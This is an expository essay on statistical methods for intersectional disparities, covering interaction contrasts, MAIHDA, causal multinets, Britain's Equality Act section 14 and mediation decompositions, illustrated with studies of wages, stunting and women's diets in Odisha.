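The joint gap in unemployment between Black men from poorer families and white men from richer ones is 13.4 percentage points. Race accounts for 5.5 of them (12.0 - 6.5) and class for 2.3 (8.8 - 6.5). The remaining 5.6 points, about two fifths of the gap, are what the study calls the excess intersectional disparity, which is the same quantity as the interaction contrast. In this case the excess is also positive on the multiplicative scale, because multiplying the two single risk ratios predicts unemployment of 16.2% for Black men from poorer families, well below the study's figure of 19.9%.

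How much of the gap is attributed to each attribute "alone" depends on which group is the baseline. Low childhood status is associated with 2.3 points more unemployment among white men but 7.9 points more among Black men, and the racial gap is 5.5 points among men from richer families but 11.1 among those from poorer ones. The figures of 5.5 for race and 2.3 for childhood status are correct only when the most privileged group is the baseline. Starting from the worst-off group, changing only race corresponds to a difference of 11.1 points and changing only childhood status to 7.9, which together exceed the whole gap.

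For wages, by contrast, the same comparison gave an excess of about zero, with a joint gap of -0.26 in the logarithm of wages, or wages about 23% lower. Jackson (2017), in *Explaining intersectionality through description, counterfactual thinking, and mediation analysis*, ran a similar regression as a first step towards estimating how much of the gap test scores explain. Adjusted for age, the joint gap was -0.29. Race and class each contributed -0.16, and the interaction was 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05. A 95% interval would run from about -0.08 to 0.12, so the interaction could still account for more than a quarter of the joint gap.

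Whether the two disadvantages interact also depends on the scale. A gap of -0.16 in log wages means wages about 15% lower. Two such gaps with no interaction in log wages make wages about 27% lower, which is slightly less than the 30% from adding the losses in dollars. On either scale, Black men from poorer families earn far less.

A doubly disadvantaged group can do very badly even when there is no interaction. *Languishing in the crossroad*, a review of research on mental health inequalities, describes two studies that looked for an excess on the additive scale, one for psychological distress and the other for depression and antisocial behaviour. Neither found a statistically significant excess. Detecting an interaction takes a large sample, so these results are weak evidence that none exists. A third study in the review measured the joint gap instead. It compared immigrant women in Sweden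 who had low incomes with Swedish-born men who had high ones, and found that the women's odds of depressive symptoms were 2.73 times higher. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities*, which studied young adults in Britain during the pandemic, also distinguishes effects from experiences, since groups can have very different experiences and still show no significant interaction in an outcome.

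The excess can also be negative. In *When social identities intersect*, Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same decomposition to religion and caste in India, using five national surveys of children's growth between 1992 and 2021. They estimated from their model that stunting, or low height for age, affected 34.7% of Hindu children of the most advantaged castes, 39.2% of Muslim children of such castes, 39.5% of Hindu children of the Scheduled Castes, whom others once treated as "untouchable", and 38.5% of Muslim children who identify with those castes. The gaps for one disadvantage alone are 4.5 and 4.8 points, but the gap for both together is only 3.8, so the interaction contrast is 3.8 − 4.5 − 4.8 = −5.5 points. Children with both disadvantages are still worse off than children with neither. The negative sign means only that the second disadvantage did not make stunting more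 common, and even that is uncertain because the interval for Muslim children of the Scheduled Castes runs from 35.1 to 42.3%.

### Prediction and cause

An interaction term can improve a prediction, but like the group rates it comes from, it does not identify a cause. For example, suppose a company has two plants, one that hires 60% of its applicants and another that hires 20%, and neither considers race or gender. White men, white women and Black men apply to the two plants in equal numbers, so each group has a hiring rate of 40%. Nine in ten Black women live near the stricter plant and apply there, so their rate is 24%. The interaction contrast is -16 percentage points. It would be the same at a company with a single plant whose manager hired 40% of every other group but marked down Black women so that only 24% were hired. The regression fits both companies equally well, so it cannot show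 whether the gap comes from where Black women apply or from how a manager treats them.

An interaction of zero is just as ambiguous. If the manager's bias lowered Black women's average by 16 points and a training scheme for Black women raised it by the same amount, b3 would be zero even though the bias still existed. A causal claim that the effects of two attributes don't just add up needs a counterfactual definition, and counterfactual quantities can be inferred from group averages only under further assumptions.

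Jackson and colleagues presented their decomposition as a description of how outcomes differ between groups, but the epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz read it as more than a description. According to Jackson, she questioned in a 2017 commentary whether race can be a cause. She also thought that separating the contributions of race and class contradicts the idea that the two constitute each other, since on that idea neither exists separately. She pointed out that the comparison group for the class gap, white people from poorer families, benefits from white privilege. On this view, the 2.3 points of unemployment attributed to class are the effect of class disadvantage on people who have that privilege.

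Jackson answered that the study had not treated race as a cause or considered what would happen to anyone if their race were different. "Race" was shorthand for the legacy of slavery, legal segregation and later discrimination. The arithmetic is also older than the use of counterfactual methods in epidemiology, so using it does not commit a researcher to those methods. On mutual constitution, Jackson argued that equal numbers do not imply identical experiences. Racism can take different forms for poorer and richer Black people and still disadvantage both groups by the same number of percentage points. The decomposition measures the size of the disadvantage, and qualitative research is needed to find out what form it takes. Jackson accepted the point about white privilege and defined the class gap as the gap among people whose ancestors did not endure the legacy of slavery and discrimination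 and who may benefit from it.

The reply defends the joint gap well. Schwartz's objections hardly affect that measure, because one can compare the best- and worst-placed groups without dividing the difference between race and class. The reply is less convincing about the excess. Jackson calls a positive excess "a clear indication that intersectional processes are contributing to the joint disparity", but at the company with two plants, the distance to a plant produces the excess disadvantage of 16 points. Segregated housing may explain where Black women live, and that may be an intersectional process too, but the evidence for it would come from the history of the housing. The interaction contrast would only be a reason to look for that evidence.

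Jackson also holds that disparities are counterfactual by nature, because calling a gap avoidable means imagining a world without it. This is slightly at odds with the claim to be only describing, but the two positions are compatible if the imagined change is to racism and poverty and not to anyone's race. Jackson recommends this approach for the next step, asking how much the joint gap would shrink if a changeable factor, such as schooling, were equal across groups. Schwartz agreed that counterfactual methods could help identify factors to target.

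### How researchers use interaction terms

Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, reviewed 707 articles published up to May 2020, of which 681 analysed data. Of these, 196 used regression with interaction terms, and 202 used regression on merged categories or ran a separate regression for each category. Because the two approaches are equivalent, the choice between them is largely a matter of presentation. Another 118 used regressions without interaction terms, which assume that the figure for Black women is the sum of separate terms for race and gender and so rule out the intersectional effect under study.

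Scale was a bigger problem than the choice between these methods. Of the 196 papers with interaction terms, 73 used linear models, which give additive interactions directly. The other 123 used models that work in logarithms, and only nine of those papers took the extra steps to report an additive interaction. In all, 57% reported interactions only on the multiplicative scale, which Bauer and colleagues consider less relevant to both causation and public health impact. In the layoff example above, such a paper could report "no interaction" between race and gender and omit the extra 5 points.

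Many papers also omitted results that readers needed to check the analysis. Among 617 papers with clearly defined groups, 81% used a method that lets every group have its own estimate, but only 58% reported results for all the groups they were interested in. Researchers often adjusted for further variables without explaining their role, although such adjustments can change what an interaction means. Chatterjee and colleagues adjusted for household wealth and the mother's education, both of which they describe as linked to caste and religion. If caste and religion affect wealth, and wealth affects growth, the adjustment removes part of the disadvantage before the decomposition begins.

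Bauer and colleagues also object to treating an interaction as a test of intersectionality. In their view, researchers using the theory should not assume that groups are alike, but the theory does not predict that the most marginalized group will always do worst or that disadvantages will always multiply. On this reading, a zero or negative b3 is a finding about one outcome and does not refute the theory. Beccia and Zubizarreta (2026), in *Interaction Effects Are Only a Piece of the Puzzle*, recommend a newer method for studying intersectional inequities, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA).

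MAIHDA is an answer to the problem of too many coefficients. Evans (2026) sets it beside the ordinary regression on woman, Black and their product. The multilevel version keeps the two single terms and replaces the product with a deviation u for each group:

y = b0 + b1 × G + b2 × R + u + e,

where e is the individual's own error. The model treats the deviations as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, which pulls every group towards the sum of its parts, and small groups most. If individual variance is ten times the variance between groups, a group of five people keeps a third of its observed deviation and a group of 500 keeps 98%. Leckie compared such estimates with simple averages, using known population values as the standard. The multilevel estimates were generally more accurate, with the greatest value where inequalities were subtle or marginalized groups had little data.

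The gain in accuracy depends on the presumption that most of the disadvantage observed in a small group is bad luck. In a group of five, a real and severe disadvantage would look the same. This resembles the optimist's presumption in Himmelreich and colleagues' score for small groups. It may be sensible for a survey, but it is harder to defend in an audit, where the smallest group may be the one with the complaint.

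Wilkes and Karimi also criticised the method in 2024, arguing for keeping ordinary regression with interaction terms. *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach* (2024) replied that their concerns were unfounded. Bashir argued in 2026 that, because of the pull towards the centre, the estimated variation between groups describes a hypothetical population in which all groups are the same size, and inequality there may differ from inequality in the real population. Bashir also argues that the results fit several social theories equally well, including some unrelated to intersectionality, and that the method is best understood as a descriptive tool. Applied to the company with two plants, it would show that Black women do worse than the sum of the race and gender effects predicts, but not whether a manager or a bus route was responsible.

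## Two causal readings of intersectionality

In *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) propose reading some claims about intersectionality as claims about causes rather than group averages. They were responding to social scientists who found it hard to derive testable predictions from the literature. Their paper describes two causal readings. Non-additive intersectionality means that the effect of two attributes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Switch intersectionality means that some cause operates only on people at a particular intersection.

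### Non-additive intersectionality

The first idea was already common. *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* cites a 2008 paper by the psychologist Lisa Bowleg with the title "When Black + Lesbian + Woman ≠ Black Lesbian Woman". The causal version replaces the averages that researchers observe with averages that would result from an intervention. The expression E[Y | G = 1] is the average outcome among women. The expression E[Y | do(G = 1)] is the average outcome if everyone in the population were a woman and nothing changed except what gender itself affects. The two can differ when a third factor influences both the attribute and the outcome, as birthplace may for race. (Whether it makes sense to intervene on race at all is a separate dispute.)

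In the notation used so far, the four formulas are:

(1) effect of gender = E[Y | do(G = 1)] - E[Y | do(G = 0)]

(2) effect of race = E[Y | do(R = 1)] - E[Y | do(R = 0)]

(3) joint effect = E[Y | do(G = 1, R = 1)] - E[Y | do(G = 0, R = 0)]

(4) joint effect ≠ effect of gender + effect of race.

An outcome shows non-additive intersectionality if it satisfies (4). The joint effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and as with any interaction, whether (4) holds can depend on the scale of Y.

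The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva list this causal reading among many rivals, which take intersectionality to be about the nature of social kinds, about experience, or about the limits of antidiscrimination law. They worry that any general hypothesis of this sort leads to a regress, which could resemble the one Kong found in merged groups, where groups keep being divided until only single individuals remain. Formula (4) avoids this if researchers use it modestly, because it concerns two named attributes, one outcome and one population, and implies nothing about a third attribute.

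### What the condition misses

Formula (4) has a different problem, shown by the following calculation, which is not Bright and colleagues' own. Formula (1) changes everyone's gender but leaves their race unchanged, so it gives an average of gender's effect on white people and its effect on Black people, weighted by the size of each group. Formula (2) averages the effect of race over men and women in the same way.

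Let p be the share of Black people in the population and q the share of women. Take the regression with an interaction term, write h for the interaction coefficient, and read the equation causally:

Y = b0 + b1 × G + b2 × R + h × G × R + e,

where the error e is unrelated to either attribute. Becoming a woman changes the outcome by b1 for a white person and by b1 + h for a Black person. Therefore:

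effect of gender = (1 - p) × b1 + p × (b1 + h) = b1 + hp

effect of race = (1 - q) × b2 + q × (b2 + h) = b2 + hq

joint effect = b1 + b2 + h.

Subtracting the first two from the third leaves

joint effect - sum of single effects = h(1 - p - q).

This holds even if race and gender are not independent in the population, because intervening on gender does not change who is Black.

The difference is zero when h is zero, as it should be, but it is also zero whenever p and q add up to 1, however large h is. Suppose the outcome is an hourly wage that starts at $20 for white men, with b1 = -2, b2 = -1 and h = -4.

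| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | $20 | $18 |
| Black | $19 | $13 |

If half the population is Black and half are women, formula (1) gives -2 - 4 × 0.5 = -4 for gender, and formula (2) gives -1 - 4 × 0.5 = -3 for race. These sum to the joint effect, 13 - 20 = -7. By condition (4) there is no intersectionality here, although $4 of the $7 that Black women lose comes from the combination of race and gender.

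Choosing another pair of groups does not help, because every comparison that changes both attributes looks additive in this population. For example, if a white woman became a Black man, her wage would rise by $1. The average effect of changing gender is +$4 and that of changing race is -$3, which also add up to +$1.

Outside this special case, the condition usually detects the interaction but gets its size wrong. With 14% Black people and 50% women, roughly the American shares, the factor 1 - p - q is 0.36, so an interaction of -$4 shows up as about -$1.44. The sign can also flip. In a care company that treats each group the same as before, but where 60% of the staff are Black and 80% are women, the effect of gender is -$4.40 and that of race is -$4.20. These add up to -$8.60, but the joint effect is still -$7, so Black women seem to do $1.60 better than expected from the sum of the two effects.

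Statisticians who design experiments have long known the arithmetic behind the half-and-half case. In a factorial trial with two treatments, A and B, researchers assign patients to neither treatment, to one of them or to both. As *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts, Frank Yates defined the main effect of A as the average of its effect without B and its effect with B. If n, a, b and ab are the mean outcomes for neither, A alone, B alone and both, then

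main effect of A = ½[(a - n) + (ab - b)]

main effect of B = ½[(b - n) + (ab - a)].

When we add the two lines, a and b cancel, leaving ab - n. Yates's main effects therefore always add up to the joint effect, even for two drugs that are harmless separately and lethal together.

Averages of this kind are legitimate for other purposes. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a family of them, with weights chosen by the researcher, and describes the version weighted by the population's make-up as an intuitive summary of a main effect. If a government wants to know how much women's wages would change on average if employers stopped penalizing women, it should weight white and Black women by their numbers. But an average over Black and white people already contains part of the interaction, so it cannot serve as the benchmark for detecting one.

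The remedy is to measure each single effect with the other attribute at its reference value. The effect of gender becomes

E[Y | do(G = 1, R = 0)] - E[Y | do(G = 0, R = 0)] = b1,

and the effect of race becomes b2 in the same way. The joint effect minus these two is h, whatever p and q are. This is the interaction contrast from the previous section, with interventions in place of observed group averages. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) defines additive interaction in this way too, as the change in one variable's effect when another variable changes and all the rest stay at zero. In the wage example, being Black changes the effect of being a woman from -2 to -6, and being a woman changes the effect of being Black from -1 to -5. Both changes are -4. The definition also makes clear what happens with a third attribute: if zero means "not disabled",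 the contrast for race and gender describes people without disabilities.

Formulas (1) to (4) concern total effects, which combine the effects along every causal path from the attributes to the outcome. Even the repaired condition therefore cannot distinguish a manager's bias from the effect of where applicants live. If race and gender together influence where Black women live, and their addresses influence which plant they apply to, then both companies in the earlier example have a causal interaction contrast of -16 percentage points.

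### Switch intersectionality

In a switch, the attributes determine whether some third factor has any effect. Bright and colleagues give border patrols and access to shelters as examples. In *Mapping the Margins* (1991), Crenshaw described a shelter for victims of domestic violence that repeatedly refused a Latina woman because she could not prove that she was proficient in English. A language rule like this can determine whether an immigrant woman gets shelter, but it makes no difference to a woman who grew up speaking English, or to a man, whom a women's shelter would turn away anyway.

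The border-patrol example is similar. More patrols in an area can make the drive to work dangerous for someone who is both Latino and undocumented, while the neighbours hardly notice. The effect is probably not a strict switch, since patrols also stop Latino citizens. A switch is better understood as the extreme case of an interaction, where an effect is large for one group and close to zero for everyone else.

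The equation for the shelter shows how this differs from the non-additive reading. Let S = 1 if the shelter has the language rule, let M = 1 for an immigrant who speaks little English, and let Y = 1 if the shelter refuses someone who asks for a place. Leaving out the other reasons for refusal,

average of Y = k × G × M × S.

The cause of interest is now S, and the two attributes determine whom it affects. If the rule raises the chance of refusal by 60 percentage points for one applicant in twenty and does nothing to the rest, its average effect is 3 points. Someone evaluating the rule across all applicants could easily conclude that it was harmless.

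An ordinary causal graph cannot show a switch. It has an arrow from S to Y if changing S would change Y under at least one combination of Y's other causes. The language rule meets that test, so the graph needs that arrow, along with arrows from gender and immigration to Y. The same graph would describe a rule that hurts every applicant equally, but removing the rule's arrow would wrongly imply that the rule affects nobody. A graph shows which variables cause an outcome but not how they combine, so it cannot show non-additive intersectionality either. The full structural causal model can show it, because the model's equations contain the product term.

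Bright and colleagues' solution is a multinet, a set of graphs with one for each context. Here a context is a combination of attribute values. The graph for immigrant women who speak little English has an arrow from the language rule to refusal, and the graphs for the other three groups do not. In terms of probabilities,

P(Y | S, G, M) = P(Y | G, M)

in every context except G = 1 and M = 1. Computer scientists call this context-specific independence, and they worked out how to represent it and learn it from data in the 1990s.

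A causal link can also be switched off for the people at an intersection. Before 1970, a vacancy in the General Motors cushion room could lead to a job for a white woman but not for a Black woman. A single graph of the plant's hiring would have an arrow from vacancies to jobs, while a multinet would include that arrow in the white women's graph and omit it from the Black women's, showing the exclusion directly.

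Each graph in a multinet has to come from the data on its own group, so the difficulties with small groups return, and a missing arrow may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal an effect. Someone also has to choose the contexts, and with many attributes there are as many graphs as merged categories. A context should not be a consequence of the variables inside its graph. Suppose an analyst draws a separate graph for people who got a job at the plant. If race and work experience both influence who gets hired, they will be related among employees even if they are unrelated among applicants, since a Black worker may have needed more experience to get in. An arrow between them in the employees' graph would then be an artefact of the selection.

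Bright and colleagues argue only that some characteristic claims in the intersectionality literature have a testable causal interpretation. Their argument allows for other kinds of claims.

### The contrast a discrimination claim needs

The joint contrast and the interaction contrast can have opposite signs, as in the imaginary university's admissions. A court that required a harmful interaction could therefore reject the claim of a Black woman whose employer pays her less than it pays a white man.

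Section 14 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* uses the joint contrast. It prohibits treating someone less favourably "because of a combination of two relevant protected characteristics" than a person "who does not share either of those characteristics". A Black woman is therefore compared with a white man, and the relevant difference is Y11 - Y00. She does not have to find a real white man for the comparison, because she can rely on how the employer "would treat" one. In that case, her claim is explicitly counterfactual. She also does not have to show that she could have won on race or sex alone.

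The section has never come into force, and the government's legislation website still marks it "prospective" (*Equality Act 2010, Section 14*). The law firm CMS concluded that people therefore cannot currently bring claims for combined discrimination. In April 2025 the government still intended to bring the section into force, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *call for evidence on equality law changes* (2025). But according to the outcome of the *Equality law call for evidence*, published on 29 October 2026, the government now intends to produce guidance on how the law protects against combined discrimination. Its summary of next steps does not mention bringing section 14 into force.

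The wording still helps to work out which contrast matters, and the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* include test cases. In one, an employer passes over a Black woman for a reception job because he thinks Black women do badly in customer service. He can point to a white woman he appointed to the same job and a Black man he employs in a similar one. If a white man would also have got the job, the outcomes are 1 for the other three groups and 0 for Black women. The joint contrast and the interaction contrast are then both -1, so the example doesn't show which one matters.

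The employer's defence relies on the single contrasts, Y10 - Y00 and Y01 - Y00, which are both zero. The woman might reply that a race claim should compare her with the white woman, since they differ only in race, and Y11 - Y10 is -1. That is a good argument under section 13, which covers single characteristics and is in force. But the employer can answer that he has nothing against Black staff as such, and on these facts he is right, because his prejudice is against Black women. Section 14 would let her directly claim discrimination against her as a Black woman. The interaction contrast is large here because each single contrast is zero, which helps to explain why she needs section 14, but she would not have to prove a large interaction contrast to use it.

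The two measures differ in another example in the notes. An insurer charges a Black woman £100, a white woman £100, a Black man £50 and a white man £50. The joint contrast is £50 and the interaction contrast is 100 - 100 - 50 + 50 = 0. The Black woman's claim fails, and the reason given in the notes is an exception in the Act rather than the zero interaction. The whole difference is due to sex, and the exception then allowed insurers to charge women and men different premiums in certain circumstances. Under section 14, a lawful excuse for either characteristic defeats the combined claim. Without the exception, she would have an ordinary claim for sex discrimination. A joint contrast is therefore not enough by itself, since the claimant still has to establish what caused it and whether the law permits that cause.

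Suppose instead that an employer pays women $2 an hour less and Black workers $1 less, so that a Black woman earns $3 less than a white man. The interaction contrast is zero, but both characteristics contribute to her loss. She appears to have a claim for the full $3 on the wording of section 14.

*Why it is time to implement Section 14 of the Equality Act*, from the Institute for Employment Studies, gives the example of a Black woman with poorer employment outcomes than Black men or white women. Those are the differences Y11 - Y01 and Y11 - Y10, and each holds one attribute fixed at the claimant's own value. Neither is the comparison in the Act. If an employer pays a Black woman the same as white women, but pays both less than white men, the comparison with white women shows no difference.

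A difference in group averages is not quite the legal comparison either. In the reception example, the rival candidates have equivalent qualifications and experience, because the question is whether the employer treated this woman differently from a similar person with other characteristics. If X stands for her qualifications, and X(11) for the qualifications she actually has as a Black woman, the comparison is

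Y(11, X(11)) - Y(00, X(11)).

This is a direct effect like the one in the layoff case, except that it holds the mediator at the claimant's own level instead of a white man's. This contrast fits Section 14 because the section covers only direct discrimination. In DeGraffenreid, General Motors would have laid off a white man hired in June 1973 just as it laid off Emma DeGraffenreid, so the difference is 1 - 1 = 0. The section would help a Black woman whom the company had refused to hire in 1965, but it would not cover the seniority rule, because the comparison holds the claimant's date of hire fixed.

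## How mediators produce intersectional disadvantage

Section 14 compares a Black woman with a white man who has the same qualifications, which leaves out how she came to have them. Much of a disadvantage can arise at that earlier stage, as it did with the hiring dates at General Motors. *Methods for analytic intercategorical intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer and Scheim, 2019) argued that quantitative work on intersectionality had mostly used merged categories or interaction terms to describe unequal outcomes. That work had neglected the processes that produce those outcomes, such as discrimination, even though these processes are what a policy could change.

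### Exposure, effect and construct

A mediator can disadvantage Black women in three ways, which Jackson and Tyler VanderWeele named in a 2019 commentary on Bauer and Scheim's article. Differential exposure means Black women have more of a harmful mediator or less of a helpful one, such as fewer years of seniority. Differential effect means the same amount of the mediator affects them differently. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* repeats Bauer's example that being called names may affect an upper-class white man differently from a racialized woman in precarious work with a history of oppression. A differential construct is a mediator that exists only for people at a particular intersection, or that means something different there.

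Bauer and Scheim illustrated exposure to discrimination and its effect with an online panel of 2,542 people in Canada and the United States. They divided people by ethnoracial group and by whether they belonged to a sexual or gender minority. They compared psychological distress in 11 groups with distress in a reference group, white people outside those minorities, who reported the least discrimination. They split each difference into three parts: the part that would remain if the group faced the reference group's level of discrimination, the part due to unequal levels of discrimination, and the part due to its unequal effects.

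Constructs are harder to handle because one group's may have no equivalent in another. Harnois and Ifatunji (2010), in *Gendered measures, gendered models*, argued that some racial discrimination may be specific to one gender and that most surveys failed to allow for this. Suppose a supervisor makes sexual remarks that draw on stereotypes about Black women. Nobody can say how much the same remarks would harm a white man, because they would mean something else if said to him. A researcher can either study the remarks only among Black women or count them as workplace harassment, which every group can experience, but the broader category loses what was particular about them.

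Few studies test how mediators produce intersectional disadvantage. A review of nutrition research, *The Extent, Range, and Nature of Quantitative Nutrition Research*, found three studies that tested for differential exposure and five that tested for differential effect. In one American study, darker skin was associated with higher odds of obesity among women but not among men. Racial differences in income and economic hardship accounted for part of the association among women, but perceived stress and discrimination did not.

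### Three models with the same averages

A hypothetical employer ranks applicants by a score Y, which depends on a skills test X. The average of Y is 10 for white men, 8 for Black men, 8 for white women and 4 for Black women. The joint contrast is 4 - 10 = -6 and the interaction contrast is 4 - 8 - 8 + 10 = -2. In each model below, Y equals X for everyone except Black women.

| Model | Black women's average X | How the employer scores them | Average Y now | Average Y if everyone's X were 10 | Average Y if the employer scored them like everyone else |
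|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Y = X | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | Y = 2/3 × X | 4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | Y = X - 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A product category and an interaction term each give the same results for all three models, because the four group averages of Y are the same in each model. The remedies differ. Training that brought everyone's X up to 10 would close the whole gap in Model A, but would leave Black women 3.3 points behind in Model B and 2 points behind in Model C. A ban on scoring Black women differently would have no effect in Model A.

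The interaction contrast also doesn't reliably show whether the training worked. In Model B, training raises Black men and white women to 10 and Black women to 6.7. Black women gain the most, yet the contrast widens from -2 to -3.3 because the training completely removes the disadvantages of Black men and white women.

Measuring X distinguishes Model A from Models B and C, since Black women's average X is 4 in Model A and 6 in the other two. To tell B from C, the analyst must compare Black women with one another. A Black woman who gets 9 on the test has a score of 6 in Model B and 7 in Model C, while one who gets 3 has a score of 2 in Model B and 1 in Model C. The analyst therefore needs enough Black women with varied test results.

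A common method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, splits a gap between groups into a part explained by differences in their characteristics and an unexplained part. With white men's scoring as the standard, characteristics explain 4 of the 6 points in both Model B and Model C. *Decomposing mental health inequities* applied the method to a gap of 1.83 points on a mental health scale between ethnic minority women and the rest of the UK population. Characteristics such as home ownership explained 85% of the gap in one version of the model and 38% in another, so the split between exposure and effect depended heavily on the analysts' choices.

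Poor measurement can also make one model look like another. Suppose X is instead a survey measure of how fairly employers have treated someone, and Model A is true. If the survey omits mistreatment aimed specifically at Black women, it might record their average as 6 when it is really 4. The analyst would then find the direct penalty that Model C describes, even though the whole gap came from exposure.

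### The four-way decomposition

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes as a unification of mediation and interaction, separates all three models. For each group, let x be the average of X, let w be what each point of X is worth, and let s be what Y would be if X were zero. The group's average outcome is then s + w × x. The gap between group 1 and a reference group 0 is the sum of four parts:

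controlled direct effect = s1 - s0

interaction only = (w1 - w0) × x0

mediation only = w0 × (x1 - x0)

mediated interaction = (w1 - w0) × (x1 - x0).

With white men as the reference group, Black women's gap of -6 divides as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | 0 | -2 |
| Interaction only | 0 | -3.3 | 0 |
| Mediation only | -6 | -4 | -4 |
| Mediated interaction | 0 | +1.3 | 0 |

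The +1.3 for Black women in Model B arises only because the employer gives them less for every test point, so a low result hurts them less than it would hurt a white man. The positive coefficient therefore doesn't mean they have an advantage.

Bauer and Scheim used a three-way version, which combines the controlled direct effect and the interaction-only part. For Model B, +1.3 would count as the part due to unequal effects and the loss of 3.3 would fall under group membership, although unequal credit for X causes that loss too. The group-membership label fits better when the mediator is discrimination and the reference group experiences very little of it, because x0 is then close to zero and the interaction-only part nearly disappears.

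A related weakness of the four-way version is that measuring X from 10 instead of 0 moves the -3.3 from the interaction-only component to the controlled direct effect. The decomposition is easiest to interpret when zero has a natural meaning, such as not taking part in a programme.

### Test scores and wages

Jackson followed the 2016 decomposition of joint gaps with a mediation analysis of wages among American men. The mediator was the score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which Jackson treated as a measure of skills people acquire before they start work. Jackson asked how far the gap in log wages would shrink if every group had the same distribution of scores as white men from richer families, and estimated this by adding test scores to the wage regression described earlier.

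| Gap in log wages | Before | After equalizing test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Race, among men from richer families | -0.16 | -0.11 |
| Class, among white men | -0.16 | -0.12 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Joint gap | -0.29 | -0.21 |

Black men from poorer families would go from earning about 25% less than white men from richer families to earning about 19% less. They would gain the most, but would still earn less than Black men from richer families or white men from poorer families earned before the change.

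The interaction was indistinguishable from zero both with and without test scores in the model. In a linear regression like Jackson's, adding test scores can change the interaction only if average scores also show an interaction between race and class. The estimate did not change, which suggests that the race and class gaps in test scores are roughly additive. A researcher who looked for mediators only where there was an interaction would have missed test scores, which account for more than a quarter of the joint gap.

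Jackson's regression assumes that each point on the test has the same effect on wages in every group, which rules out Model B. Jackson considers unequal effects plausible and supplies general formulas that allow for them, but the figures above come from the simpler version. The imagined change is also vague, as Jackson admits, because test scores can be raised in several ways. Better schools, for example, might affect wages differently from coaching for the test.

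### Women's diets in Odisha

*Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* (Fivian, Harris-Fry and colleagues, 2025) allows for both unequal exposure and unequal effects. It uses a trial in a poor rural district of Odisha, India, that randomly assigned 148 clusters of villages to one of three programmes or a control group. In the programmes, women's groups watched and discussed short videos about growing nutritious food, and in some villages also about diet. One programme combined the farming videos with meetings where women identified local nutrition problems and planned solutions.

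The analysis covers 3,294 mothers of children under two in the 111 clusters that had a programme. The outcome was whether a woman had eaten from at least five of ten food groups the previous day. The mediator was participation, defined as belonging to a self-help group and attending at least one session in the past six months. About 30% of the women met this definition. Fivian and colleagues divided the women by whether they belonged to a scheduled tribe, one of India's officially recognized tribal communities, and by either wealth or schooling. The following figures are for schooling in the two programmes without planning meetings.

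| | Took part | Diverse diet, non-participants | Diverse diet, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tribal, five or more years of school | 36% | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| Tribal, five or more years | 30% | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Non-tribal, under five years | 26% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Tribal, under five years | 23% | 18.9% | 23.4% |

(Fivian and colleagues print 21% where the table has 26%, because they divide by 144 women in a group that they elsewhere count as 114.)

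Among women with one disadvantage, the share with diverse diets was about 15 percentage points higher for participants than for comparable non-participants. The difference was 4.5 points for women with both disadvantages and close to zero for women with neither. With these figures, and with tribal women as the reference group, the formula breaks down the gap in favour of non-tribal women, in percentage points.

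| | Five or more years of school | Under five years |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Interaction only | -4.5 | 2.6 |
| Mediation only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mediated interaction | -0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total gap | 3.4 | 15.2 |

Fivian and colleagues express each part relative to the rate among tribal women. On that scale, unequal benefits narrowed the tribal gap by 11 points among women with more schooling and widened it by 13 among women with less. Among all women, unequal benefits narrowed the gap by 9 points, so an analysis of tribe alone would have missed the widening. In the programme with planning meetings, unequal benefits widened the gap among women with less schooling by 8 points. Unequal participation rates widened no gap by more than 4 points.

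Differential effect therefore seems to have mattered more here than differential exposure. An earlier evaluation of the trial may explain this, since it found that women with little land, water or family support felt less able to adopt what the videos recommended. But the groups are small. The estimate for non-tribal women with little schooling is based on 30 participants, and a simple 95% interval for their 15.7-point difference runs from about -5 to +36. Fivian and colleagues acknowledge the lack of statistical power and looked for consistent trends instead of testing each difference.

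Calling these differences benefits of participation also requires a strong assumption, because the trial randomized villages but the women chose whether to attend. More motivated women may have attended more and eaten better anyway. Fivian and colleagues did not adjust for such factors, because motivation may itself depend on social position, and adjusting for it could hide part of the inequality they wanted to measure. That is a fair reason for caution, but the confounding remains. Comparing each group's diets between programme and control villages would avoid this problem, although it would measure the effect of offering a programme rather than attending one.

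### Sequential ignorability

These analyses require sequential ignorability, which *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes as two assumptions. First, among people with the same measured background, no hidden factor influences both group membership and the outcome. Second, among people of the same group and background, no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Motivation would violate the second assumption in Odisha.

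The precise version is stricter. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) requires, in the notation used here, that

Y(a, x) is independent of X(b), given group b and the same background,

even when a and b are different groups. For a white man, this concerns the score he would get as a Black woman with test result x, and the test result he actually has as a white man. Nobody is in both situations, so no experiment can check the assumption directly.

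Jackson's wage analysis requires only the weaker assumption that no hidden factor influences both test scores and wages, because the hypothetical change is to test scores and not to anyone's race. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach and lets the analyst choose which background variables count as fair in defining a disparity. Even the weaker assumption is hard to satisfy, since a study would have to measure every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which Jackson calls "a very high standard."

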